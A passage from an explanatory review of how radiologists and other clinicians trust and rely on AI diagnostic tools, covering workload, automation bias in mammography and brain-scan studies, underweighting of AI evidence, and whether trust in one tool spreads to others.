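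A hard case and a long queue both raise workload, but they impair judgement differently. A hurried radiologist could judge the tool's advice if she had another minute, but one who can't interpret the scan would gain little from the extra time because she has nothing to compare the advice with. Zhang and Reicherts similarly argue that people who are very uncertain of their own answer have little choice but to follow the recommendation. Giving a radiologist fewer scans would not solve this problem, but a second opinion from a colleague might.

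Tiredness doesn't explain all over-reliance either. Zhang and Reicherts report that it grew with repeated use of an AI even when sessions were short and spread over a longer period.

### Does AI reduce the workload?

If workload changes how people use advice, a tool that reduces workload might make its own advice easier to judge. The broadest review of the evidence, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026), found 21 studies, with 2,885 participants, that measured workload or burnout with an established questionnaire.

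Thirteen of the studies tested AI scribes, which turn a recorded conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note. The scribes generally made the work feel lighter. In two studies that Gong and colleagues could combine, ratings of effort fell by 1.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.16), a very large effect. Ratings of mental demand fell by the same amount, but the two studies differed so much that the confidence interval ranged from a very large reduction to a substantial increase.

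Most of the studies on scribes compared clinicians before and after they adopted one, without a control group, and most participants were volunteers. A randomized trial with 238 physicians gives stronger evidence. Two scribes each reduced the physicians' ratings of their task load, but only one significantly reduced the time they spent on notes.

None of this shows that a diagnostic tool reduces workload. A scribe takes over a chore from the doctor, while a diagnostic tool usually gives her a second opinion on a judgement she still has to make. Gong and colleagues did not combine results from diagnostic tools because the studies were too few and too different. The table shows the main results for tools that read images or advise on patients. The figures are NASA-TLX workload scores out of 100 unless given in minutes.

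| Tool | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of prostate cancer on MRI: workload | – | no significant change |
| The same tool: reading time | 15.7 minutes | 23.1 minutes |
| Sepsis alerts in a children's emergency department | 43 | 57 |
| Advice on massive blood transfusion, in simulation | 64.5 | 57.1 |

Each reading took almost 50% longer with the prostate tool, yet the radiologists did not report a heavier workload. They may have worked at the same intensity for longer. Gong and colleagues note that diagnostic performance improved, so the extra time may not have been wasted, but a department with a fixed number of radiologists would have to take it from other work or extend their hours.

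The transfusion tool reduced workload by about 7 points compared with paper guidance. Its users needed instructions for a complicated procedure, and the tool put those instructions in a more convenient form. A sepsis alert, by contrast, interrupts a clinician so that she will consider a possibility she may already have ruled out.

Other results are harder to use. Radiology trainees reported less mental demand when a program supplied reference information as they wrote reports, but the review gives no figures. The review also reports conflicting results for PedsGuide, a mobile app that guides the care of children. Its table shows mental demand falling by almost half, but according to its discussion, the app did not lower workload. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for both imaging tools and decision support.

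### The work of checking

None of the 21 studies directly measured the effort of checking an AI's output. Gong and colleagues call this effort *verification burden* and suggest that it explains why some alerts increased workload. Their explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

False alarms are the clearest source of this work. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes radiologists who add a statement to their report explaining why they disagree with an AI's finding. Some hospitals keep a permanent record of the AI's marks, and people may judge a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality that the AI detected. Radiologists therefore have a reason to document their disagreement even when they are sure the alarm is false.

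The time adds up when disease is rare. The tool in the earlier example raises 108 alarms per 1,000 scans, of which 99 are false. If the radiologist spends 90 seconds checking each alarm and another 30 seconds explaining each false one, the alarms take about three and a half hours. To make up that time, she would have to read each of the other 892 scans about 14 seconds faster.

An expert who reads scans with an AI tool could save time by looking less carefully at scans without a mark, but then she would be relying on the tool not to miss anything. If she searches every scan as carefully as before and also checks every mark, the tool adds work unless it makes the search quicker. A tool can therefore save time partly by encouraging the reliance that leads to errors of omission.

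Studies do not clearly show that AI reduces reading time. Parikh and Lexa discuss a systematic review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time reported that AI reduced it, but when the reviewers combined comparable studies, they found no significant effect. More than half of the 48 studies had actual or potential conflicts of interest.

People may also misjudge how much work a tool saves them. Participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) rated a decision task as less mentally demanding with AI than without it, even when the interface required extra thought. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used a second task to measure the mental load of reading computer code. With AI assistance, people responded to the second task about 9% more slowly for short code, 15% for medium-length code and 10% for long code. Their responses remained slower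 during a later quiz without the AI.

These results come from reading code, which differs from diagnosis, and the slower responses may partly reflect the effort of dividing attention between the code and the AI. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a diagnostic tool by a questionnaire alone. A radiologist might honestly report that a tool makes her work easier even though it leaves her less attention for everything else.

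The long-term effects on radiologists are equally unclear. Parikh and Lexa compare two large Chinese surveys. In one, of 6,726 radiologists, burnout was slightly more common among AI users (40.9%) than non-users (38.6%), and the risk was higher still for users who had a high workload or disliked the technology. In the other, radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. Neither survey can show cause and effect. For example, overworked departments may be quicker to buy AI, and radiologists who find it exhausting may stop using it.

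### Does a busy expert always over-rely?

The pathology and puzzle experiments partly support the common argument that busy people accept more advice, including more wrong advice, because they have less attention for checking it. Other studies found the opposite.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) treats withholding advice as one way to reduce the burden on users. It cites a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which diagnostic radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI results because reconciling them with their own was too demanding. It also cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer recommendations when they receive a great many, which is known as *alert fatigue*, and that people follow an algorithm's advice less when it takes more effort to process.

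Experiments on time pressure have also had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less.

A higher workload can also lower trust. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) lists a study in which a higher cognitive workload reduced clinicians' trust in an AI system. *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis, found that people who reported a higher workload trusted an AI assistant less. The thesis result is a correlation among 36 people, and distrust could instead raise workload, since people who distrust an assistant may work harder to check it.

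Experts may rely on an AI even when they trust it less. A radiologist with forty scans waiting, for example, may follow a tool she doubts. Studies of how much people say they trust an AI can therefore find that a heavy workload lowers trust, while studies of their decisions find that it increases reliance.

Workload may affect both how much people trust and how their trust changes. *Effects of Cognitive Load on Trusting Behavior* describes a game in which people decided how much to trust a partner, whose moves in fact came from a computer program. Some players also had to remember a string of characters or listen to a disturbing noise. These players trusted the partner less than the others did, and their choices depended more on the partner's last move and less on their own earlier strategy.

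If people treat a diagnostic tool like a partner in a game, which they may not, a busy radiologist who has just seen her tool make a mistake might reject its next few marks, even though it has been right hundreds of times. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (*Human Factors*, 2026) tracks how trust in AI advice changes from one trial to the next. It reports evidence that load affects some of the ways people update their trust but not others. If so, a single trust rating at the end of a session could miss much of load's effect.

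The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that a heavy workload pushes people towards whichever response takes the least effort. In the puzzle experiment, people who saw a complete answer at once could save time by accepting it. The radiologists who gave up on their tools could save time by ignoring them, because they had already formed an opinion and would have had to reconcile it with the AI's. The professional pilots whom Zhang and Reicherts describe also feared that AI would become a burden when their workload was already high, and they rejected the idea of having to review every recommendation.

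No study has tested this explanation directly across all these settings. If it is right, a heavier workload should increase reliance on advice when the advice appears first, when accepting it takes no extra step, and when the expert can't easily reach an answer alone. It should reduce reliance when she already has an answer, when she has to open or interpret the advice, or when most alarms are false. Workload should also increase reliance when disagreeing takes extra work. For example, a busy radiologist who has to write a justification every time she rejects a mark has a reason to accept marks she would otherwise dismiss.

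## When does trust improve decisions, and when does it spoil them?

A radiologist who trusts her tool more will usually accept more of its advice, both right and wrong. In the running example, she is right on 760 of 1,000 scans and the tool on 800. Suppose that a rise in trust leads her to accept an extra tenth of all the advice that contradicts her. She gains 18 right answers from the 180 scans where only the tool is right, and loses 14 from the 140 where only she is right. When trust rises evenly across all cases,

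change in right answers = extra share accepted × (tool's right answers − operator's right answers)

In this example, the gain is 0.1 × (800 − 760), or 4 more right answers. If the tool were right on only 700 scans, the same rise in trust would leave her with 6 fewer.

The effect of extra trust also depends on the kind of scan. The tool is more accurate than she is on the 800 clear scans, so trusting it more gets her about 11 more right answers there. It is less accurate than she is on the 200 scans where ribs overlap the spot, and there she gets about 7 fewer right. If she trusted the tool more on clear scans only, she would gain the 11 right answers without losing the 7.

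### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In a frequently cited experiment on over-reliance, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

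| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions but made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. The radiologists followed a lot of wrong advice, but all three groups also chose a different category about one time in five when the suggestion was right.

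These figures probably overstate what would happen in a clinic. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that this is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the answers. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that they had not compared the results with those of radiologists reading without AI. The radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms anyway, so the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% shows the difference between receiving right and wrong advice, not the harm done by using AI.

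### False marks on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included that missing comparison and used commercial software. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. When using the software, the radiologists had to look at its marks before the original images.

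Without the software, 19 of the 30 ratings that the three least experienced radiologists gave to the places it would falsely mark were "certainly not present". With the software, only 7 were. They also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false marks, up from 9. The three very experienced radiologists gave 19 ratings of "certainly not present" both with and without the software.

However, the software also helped the inexperienced radiologists most. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. Their specificity, which measures how well they avoided false alarms, fell from 81% to 66%, although that change could be due to chance. Accepting the software's marks seems to have caused both the gain and the loss. Whether the trade-off was good depends on how much worse a missed aneurysm is than an unnecessary scan, and the radiologists agreed that a miss was far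 worse.

Each group had only three radiologists, so one unusual person could have changed the result. But *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of software that detects collapsed lungs, similarly concludes from other research that junior doctors gain most from correct alerts and lose most from wrong ones. In its own data, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors may also have a lot to gain.

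### Cancers the AI did not mark

Every scan in the aneurysm study had at least one mark from the software, so the study provides little evidence about aneurysms the software misses. Many of the radiologists were not worried about such misses because they assumed the manufacturer had designed the software to miss very few.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when an AI misses a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On 14 cancers that the AI had not marked, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times per second with AI compared with 0.47 without.

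False marks had the opposite effect from the one in the aneurysm study. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers flagged a harmless area when working alone, but only two did with the AI, which gave its three marks scores between 10% and 35%. The low scores may have reassured them.

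The readers always used the AI in the second round, so both changes could also have happened because they had become less willing by then to call women back for more tests. That alone would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The small change in where they looked is some evidence that the AI played a part, but the design would have been stronger if half of the readers had started with the AI.

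AI marks can also direct attention usefully. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a different AI product. With the AI, they looked longer at the areas containing lesions and were 4% better at separating cancers from normal images, as measured by AUC, a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

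The harm from missing marks depends on how often the tool misses a cancer. If it marks 90 cancers in 100, and readers' detection of the 10 unmarked cancers falls from 71% to 39%, readers miss about 3 more cancers. To make up for that, the marks have to raise detection of the 90 marked cancers by about 4 percentage points. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI had missed 14 of 40 cancers. At that rate, readers would miss 11 more cancers in 100, and the marks would have to raise detection of the 65 marked cancers by 17 points.

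In ordinary breast screening, the gains from AI support seem to outweigh the losses. Sánchez summarises the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and the rate of cancers found between screenings was no higher. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers because the AI had not marked them, but not often enough to cancel out the benefit.

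### Radiologists who gave good advice too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on under-reliance in radiology. It reports the experiment with 227 radiologists mentioned earlier, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely. They diagnosed past patients from Stanford's hospitals in four situations: with the chest X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. They gave the probability of each condition and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

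Most participants saw different patients in each situation, but 33 diagnosed the same 60 patients in all four, with at least two weeks between repetitions. Another 35 diagnosed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers used these repeated diagnoses to estimate how much weight the radiologists gave the AI.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists paid attention to its predictions, since the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Yet the AI did not improve their accuracy on average, while the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

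The average effect combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The AI improved decisions when it gave a condition a very low probability and worsened them when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own answer, but worsened the decisions of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own:

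log(final odds) = b × (AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its output is when the condition is present than when it is absent. An ideal radiologist would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and her own view (d), and would count only the evidence that the AI added to her own. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave their own view more than three times as much weight as the AI's evidence.

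Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has a condition, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output is eight times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent, and its evidence is new to her. She should raise the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. With the estimated weights, she would raise the probability to only 34%.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this kind of underweighting reduces the benefit of advice but can't by itself make decisions worse, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction. The harm came from a second mistake, described earlier, in which radiologists overlooked the overlap between their evidence and the AI's. Both had used the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist gives one patient a 50% chance of having it while the AI gives 30%. The AI's figure is three times the average for all patients,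 so she takes it as further evidence of the condition and raises her estimate to about 59%. But the AI's figure is based on the same shadow she has already considered, and it is lower than hers, so she should probably have lowered her estimate.

The researchers used this account to predict where the AI would help. They expected a radiologist who made the second mistake to benefit from the AI on 25% of the readings, where the average error fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. They expected harm on 23%, where the error rose by 0.042. On the other 52%, the AI could have either helped or harmed, and the error rose by 0.032. Across all the readings, these changes almost cancel out.

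Persuading these radiologists to trust the AI more might therefore have helped little, because low trust can partly offset double counting, as it does in Kong and colleagues' model. They would also have needed to learn when the AI's output contained information they didn't already have.

The experiment has some limits. The AI was an academic system from 2019, and the participants did not learn whether their answers were right. The researchers also had not preregistered their analysis of the weights, but the finding that AI gave no average benefit does not depend on that analysis.

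### Prior attitudes and expertise

Users often have an opinion of AI before they try a particular tool. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals, 11 of which measured such attitudes. In two of the 11, clinicians with a negative view of AI were less likely to agree with its recommendations. In two others, clinicians accepted advice more readily when they thought it came from a person.

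None of the 11 studies tested whether these attitudes affected accuracy. The arithmetic at the start of this section suggests that enthusiasts should do better than sceptics when the tool is more accurate than they are, and worse when it is less accurate.

Another 13 studies in the review compared right and wrong advice. Wrong advice often made clinicians less accurate, but they could recognise it to some extent. They tended to trust it less, find it less useful and follow it less often than right advice.

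The evidence on expertise is mixed. AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. Of the ten studies that looked at behaviour, five found that experts followed AI advice less often and five found no clear relationship. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable to over-reliance, which is consistent with the mammography and aneurysm experiments.

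Some of this disagreement may come from the kind of error the AI made. The very experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study were not swayed by false marks, while the breast-screening readers, most of them also very experienced, overlooked many of the cancers that the AI had not marked. An expert can examine a false mark and use her knowledge to reject it, but a missing mark gives her nothing to examine. The two studies used different tasks and tools, so this explanation would need a direct test.

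### Self-confidence

When a radiologist and her tool disagree, her choice depends on how much she trusts both the tool and herself. Suppose two radiologists both expect a tool to be right 80% of the time, but one thinks she is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. The first will tend to keep her own answers, and the second will tend to accept the tool's.

Jackson and colleagues found one study in which more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice. But unfounded confidence will also make a clinician reject correct advice. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Martin, which found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from AI. Neither their experience nor their accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would gain. The link between self-knowledge and benefit is only a correlation, but it suggests that radiologists should learn how often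 they are wrong, and on which scans, as well as how often the tool is wrong.

### Why trust questionnaires predict behaviour poorly

Most radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment seemed to think well of the AI. In a survey at the end, only 16% called it inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Yet the radiologists had given its evidence about a quarter of the ideal weight.

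Legal worries, like time pressure, can lead people to rely on advice they don't trust. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up on the AI's marks for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Their decisions would look like over-reliance in a count, but teaching them about the software's weaknesses would not remove the legal worry.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 written cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. The participants accepted or rejected each one, rated their trust on a seven-point scale and then learned whether the recommendation was right.

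After adjustment for other differences, participants' trust in wrong recommendations was 0.77 points lower than in correct ones. But they accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%).

This may happen because trust varies by degrees, while accepting advice is a yes-or-no decision. A nurse who accepts any recommendation she trusts above 4 will accept both one she rates at 5.5 and one she rates at 4.7, even though she trusts the first more.

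The mismatch is more striking because one of the three questions in the trust rating asked how likely participants were to act on the recommendation, which should tie the rating more closely to behaviour than a measure of trust alone. But participants did not give their own diagnosis first, so we can't tell how many had reached the wrong answer independently. The tool was also wrong more than half of the time, unlike any tool a hospital would buy.

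People can over-rely on an AI more without reporting more trust in it. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 members of the public to diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures. Some believed that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a larger bonus for mistakes. They took longer to decide than the others and over-relied on the AI more. Yet both groups had a median trust score of 3.38 on a questionnaire afterwards. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have handed some of the responsibility to the AI, which a question about its reliability would not detect.

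Trust scores may reflect how people feel about their work more than how good it is. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals analysing data with an AI agent. Those who trusted the agent more were more confident and satisfied, and found the work less demanding, but they did not produce better work. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was also only weakly related to how involved they stayed. The sample was small and the task was not diagnosis, so these results are hypotheses for larger studies to test.

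### Fluent advice from language models

Language models' fluency may make their advice seem more certain than it is. Sánchez thinks this could plausibly increase over-reliance, but found no study that tested it directly. A direct test would give clinicians the same wrong diagnosis in confident and hesitant wording.

Jackson and colleagues review a study in which clinicians agreed with an AI more often when it told them what to do than when it presented information neutrally. In another study from the review, showing the AI's level of certainty helped clinicians overall, but they did worse when the AI appeared highly certain.

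Other experiments show that language models can mislead clinicians, but not whether fluency is the reason. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Some could consult a model whose suggestions contained serious planted errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. Because all the physicians were trained, the trial can't show whether training reduced the harm. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Part of the problem may therefore be how doctors respond to any advice when they are unsure.

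Wrong advice can also change what clinicians recommend when their diagnosis is right. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists assigned breast images a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do next, with risk estimates from a language model. When the estimate was wrong but the trainee chose the right category, 19.4% of the recommendations changed to follow the wrong estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the right recommendation, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. Recording only the diagnosis would have missed much of this over-reliance.

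These results seem to conflict with the nephrology trial described earlier, in which only one of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The doctors in that trial were mostly specialists, saw a fixed suggestion and had already given their own answer. Any of these differences could have protected them.

A language model could state its confidence as a number so that users don't have to guess it from the wording, but the number can mislead too. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents built on language models. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two agents and then gave a final answer. One question asked for the chemical element midway between boron and fluorine. The players first agreed on nitrogen, which was correct. One agent also suggested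 nitrogen, with 87% confidence, but the other wrongly suggested carbon with 93% confidence.

When players and agents disagreed, choosing between their answers based on the agents' confidence worked little better than guessing. The agents' explanations were more useful when they pointed to specific clues in the question, making players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But the features that led players to trust an explanation, such as quotations, were not the ones that predicted whether it was right.

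Teams of players and AI agents did better than either alone, although the organisers had written the questions so that people and AI would find different ones difficult. The teams still rejected correct suggestions (3.9%) more often than they gave up correct answers for wrong suggestions (1.7%). Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the agents gave the same wrong answer as the players, and the strongest teams were particularly vulnerable to this. A radiologist using two tools could have the same problem if one tool repeated her mistake, because she would then have a reason to ignore the tool that was right.

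### Should researchers measure trust at all?

Jackson and colleagues recommend that research on medical AI aim for "appropriate trust" rather than higher trust in general, so that clinicians accept AI recommendations only when trust is warranted. Acceptance is a behaviour, so researchers could check whether clinicians met this standard without asking how they felt about the AI. Sánchez, whose recommendations don't include trust, calls for studies to measure clinicians' performance with and without AI, how much they rely on it and how often they disagree with it. Agarwal and colleagues also explained their results without measuring trust, by estimating weights from the radiologists' answers.

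The argument for measuring only reliance is that it directly affects whether the final decision is right. A hospital that raised its radiologists' trust scores would not know whether it had helped any patients. Research so far gives little basis for substituting measures of trust for measures of reliance, or the reverse, because only 5 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed measured attitudes, actions and performance together.

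Reliance has weaknesses as a measure too. A reliance pattern doesn't reveal its cause. A radiologist may accept a false mark because she believes the tool is infallible or because she fears a lawsuit, and she needs different help in each case. Reliance also can't be measured until someone has used the tool, whereas clinicians' prior attitudes can give some early indication of whether they will accept its advice.

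Counts of decisions can miss other effects of trust, such as changes in confidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists sometimes kept their rating but changed how confident they were in it after seeing an AI's output. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The reliance patterns don't distinguish these cases from ones in which the AI had no influence, but a trainee who has become more confident in a wrong rating may be less likely to ask a colleague.

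Choudhury and colleagues favour measuring trust and reliance separately. They also found that participants who trusted one recommendation more tended to trust the next one more, although it concerned a different patient. If that link is causal, a tool's performance on one scan could affect how a radiologist treats its advice on the next, even when the two scans are unrelated.

Reliance and accuracy matter most for deciding whether a tool helps. Trust is more useful as a possible explanation for what people do. Researchers would learn more by asking people about their trust in the tool and their confidence in their own answers on individual cases than by using one questionnaire at the end. They could then test whether trust predicts reliance any better than self-confidence and case difficulty do. If it doesn't, a tool that adjusted its advice to a user's measured trust would be using a measure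 that does little to predict what she will do.

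## Can an expert hold a separate level of trust for each tool?

A radiologist may use one program to find collapsed lungs and another to find small tumours. She can set her trust in each program separately only if she can keep the two apart in her mind. Researchers have proposed two hypotheses about people who use several automated aids. Under *component-specific trust*, the radiologist judges each program on its own record. Under *system-wide trust*, she has one level of trust for the whole set, so errors by the tumour program also make her doubt the collapsed-lung program.

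A radiologist who holds a single level of trust for all her tools could make many more errors. Suppose she reads 100 scans for collapsed lungs and 100 for tumours, and is right on 76 of each. The collapsed-lung program is right on 95 and the tumour program on 65. With separate levels of trust, she would follow the first program and use her own reading for tumours, and get 95 + 76 = 171 of 200 right. With a single level, she would judge both programs by their average accuracy of 80%. That is better than her own 76%, so she would follow both, over-relying on the tumour program, and get only 160 right. If the tumour program's accuracy then fell to 50%, the average would drop to 72.5%. She would ignore both programs, under-relying on the collapsed-lung program, and get 152 right.

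### Experiments with gauges

Much of the later research builds on Keller and Rice's (2009) experiment in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. Thirty-six people watched two gauges for faults while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid to advise them about faults. According to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition. An unreliable aid lowered participants' trust in a reliable one, apparently because they merged their experience of both into one estimate of reliability.

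The unreliable aid made up half of that system, which could explain why it had so much influence. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also removed the second task, and the imperfect aid missed faults instead of raising false alarms. Rice and colleagues report that trust was still system-wide. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) found that giving people information and feedback about four such aids improved their overall performance. But how often people agreed with each aid showed that they still treated the four largely as one.

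Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) used eight gauges in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The unreliable aid's errors made people use the perfect ones less. False alarms did more damage than misses to how people responded to the other aids, both when those aids raised an alarm and when they were silent.

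This result is hard to explain if people simply average the reliability of the aids. Pairing a 70% reliable aid with one perfect aid gives an average of 85%, but putting it among seven perfect aids gives 96%, so averaging should have made the effect almost disappear in the larger set. People may instead give a failure far more weight than its share of the evidence.

Doubt also spreads when people only imagine a failure. In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust in Aircraft*, Winter, Rice and Reid asked people to picture a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. They trusted the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and even the video screens less than did people who pictured a flight without the mistake. Rice and colleagues repeated the survey with 94 Americans, then asked 120 others about a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. The fault lowered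 trust in the car's brakes and cruise control, among other things.

Rice and colleagues also tested whether about a dozen characteristics, including age, income and experience with automation, predicted whose doubts spread most. The only one that did was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices failed, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Each group that read about a failure had only 50 or 60 people, so the surveys could easily have missed weaker influences.

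Passengers answering a questionnaire are poor substitutes for operators, and their reaction may have been reasonable, since an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may also neglect its landing gear. Similarly, if the radiologist's two programs come from one company or were trained on the same hospital's scans, an error by one is some evidence about the other's reliability. The gauge experiments are more troubling because people lost trust in aids they could see working perfectly.

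### Operators who kept their tools apart

Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes work by Lee and Moray in the 1990s in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated subsystems. One subsystem sometimes failed, but this did not reduce trust in the other two. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), which also used a process-control simulation, found more specifically that distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems.

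The most realistic test used fighter pilots. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that Lyons and colleagues put 13 experienced pilots in a cockpit simulator, where they supervised four drones through six scenarios. In four of the scenarios, one drone made errors. *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* (Mator and Piper) describes what appears to be the same experiment while it was still running. The faulty drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself, and if the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out by radio. At the end of each scenario, the pilot picked one drone to attack a target.

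The pilots lost trust in the drone that had erred, but their trust in the other three did not fall significantly. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could have missed a small drop, and Lyons told Dolan that it needs replication. The pilots also found the faulty drone more mentally demanding than the reliable ones, so trusting each tool separately does not remove the extra workload of a poor one.

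A master's thesis from 2023 offers only weak evidence for the same conclusion. Its participants supervised three automated tasks that looked different and did different things, and when one became less reliable, their trust fell only for that task. However, a problem with the coding of one of the other tasks compromised the findings.

Lopez and colleagues tried to get people to judge each tool separately. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of the students had one voice for the whole house and half had a different voice for each room. The assistants worked perfectly for 12 rounds. In the next 48 rounds, the living-room lights failed 40% of the time. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

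| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Other three rooms (always perfect) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust changed only for the living room, which Lopez and colleagues count as component-specific trust. They count the result with one voice as system-wide trust, because one room's failures changed how people saw the others. But trust in the reliable rooms rose, the opposite of what happened with the gauges, and 65 is a better rating than 42 for lights that never fail. The students may have appreciated the reliable rooms more once they could compare them with a worse one.

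Separate voices also did not reliably change what people did. Students with one voice went from using the assistant in 34% of rounds to 51% for the reliable rooms, while those with four voices stayed at about 35%. This difference could be due to chance. Giving each of a radiologist's programs a distinct look or voice might therefore change how she rates them without changing which advice she takes.

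### Beliefs carried from one task to the next

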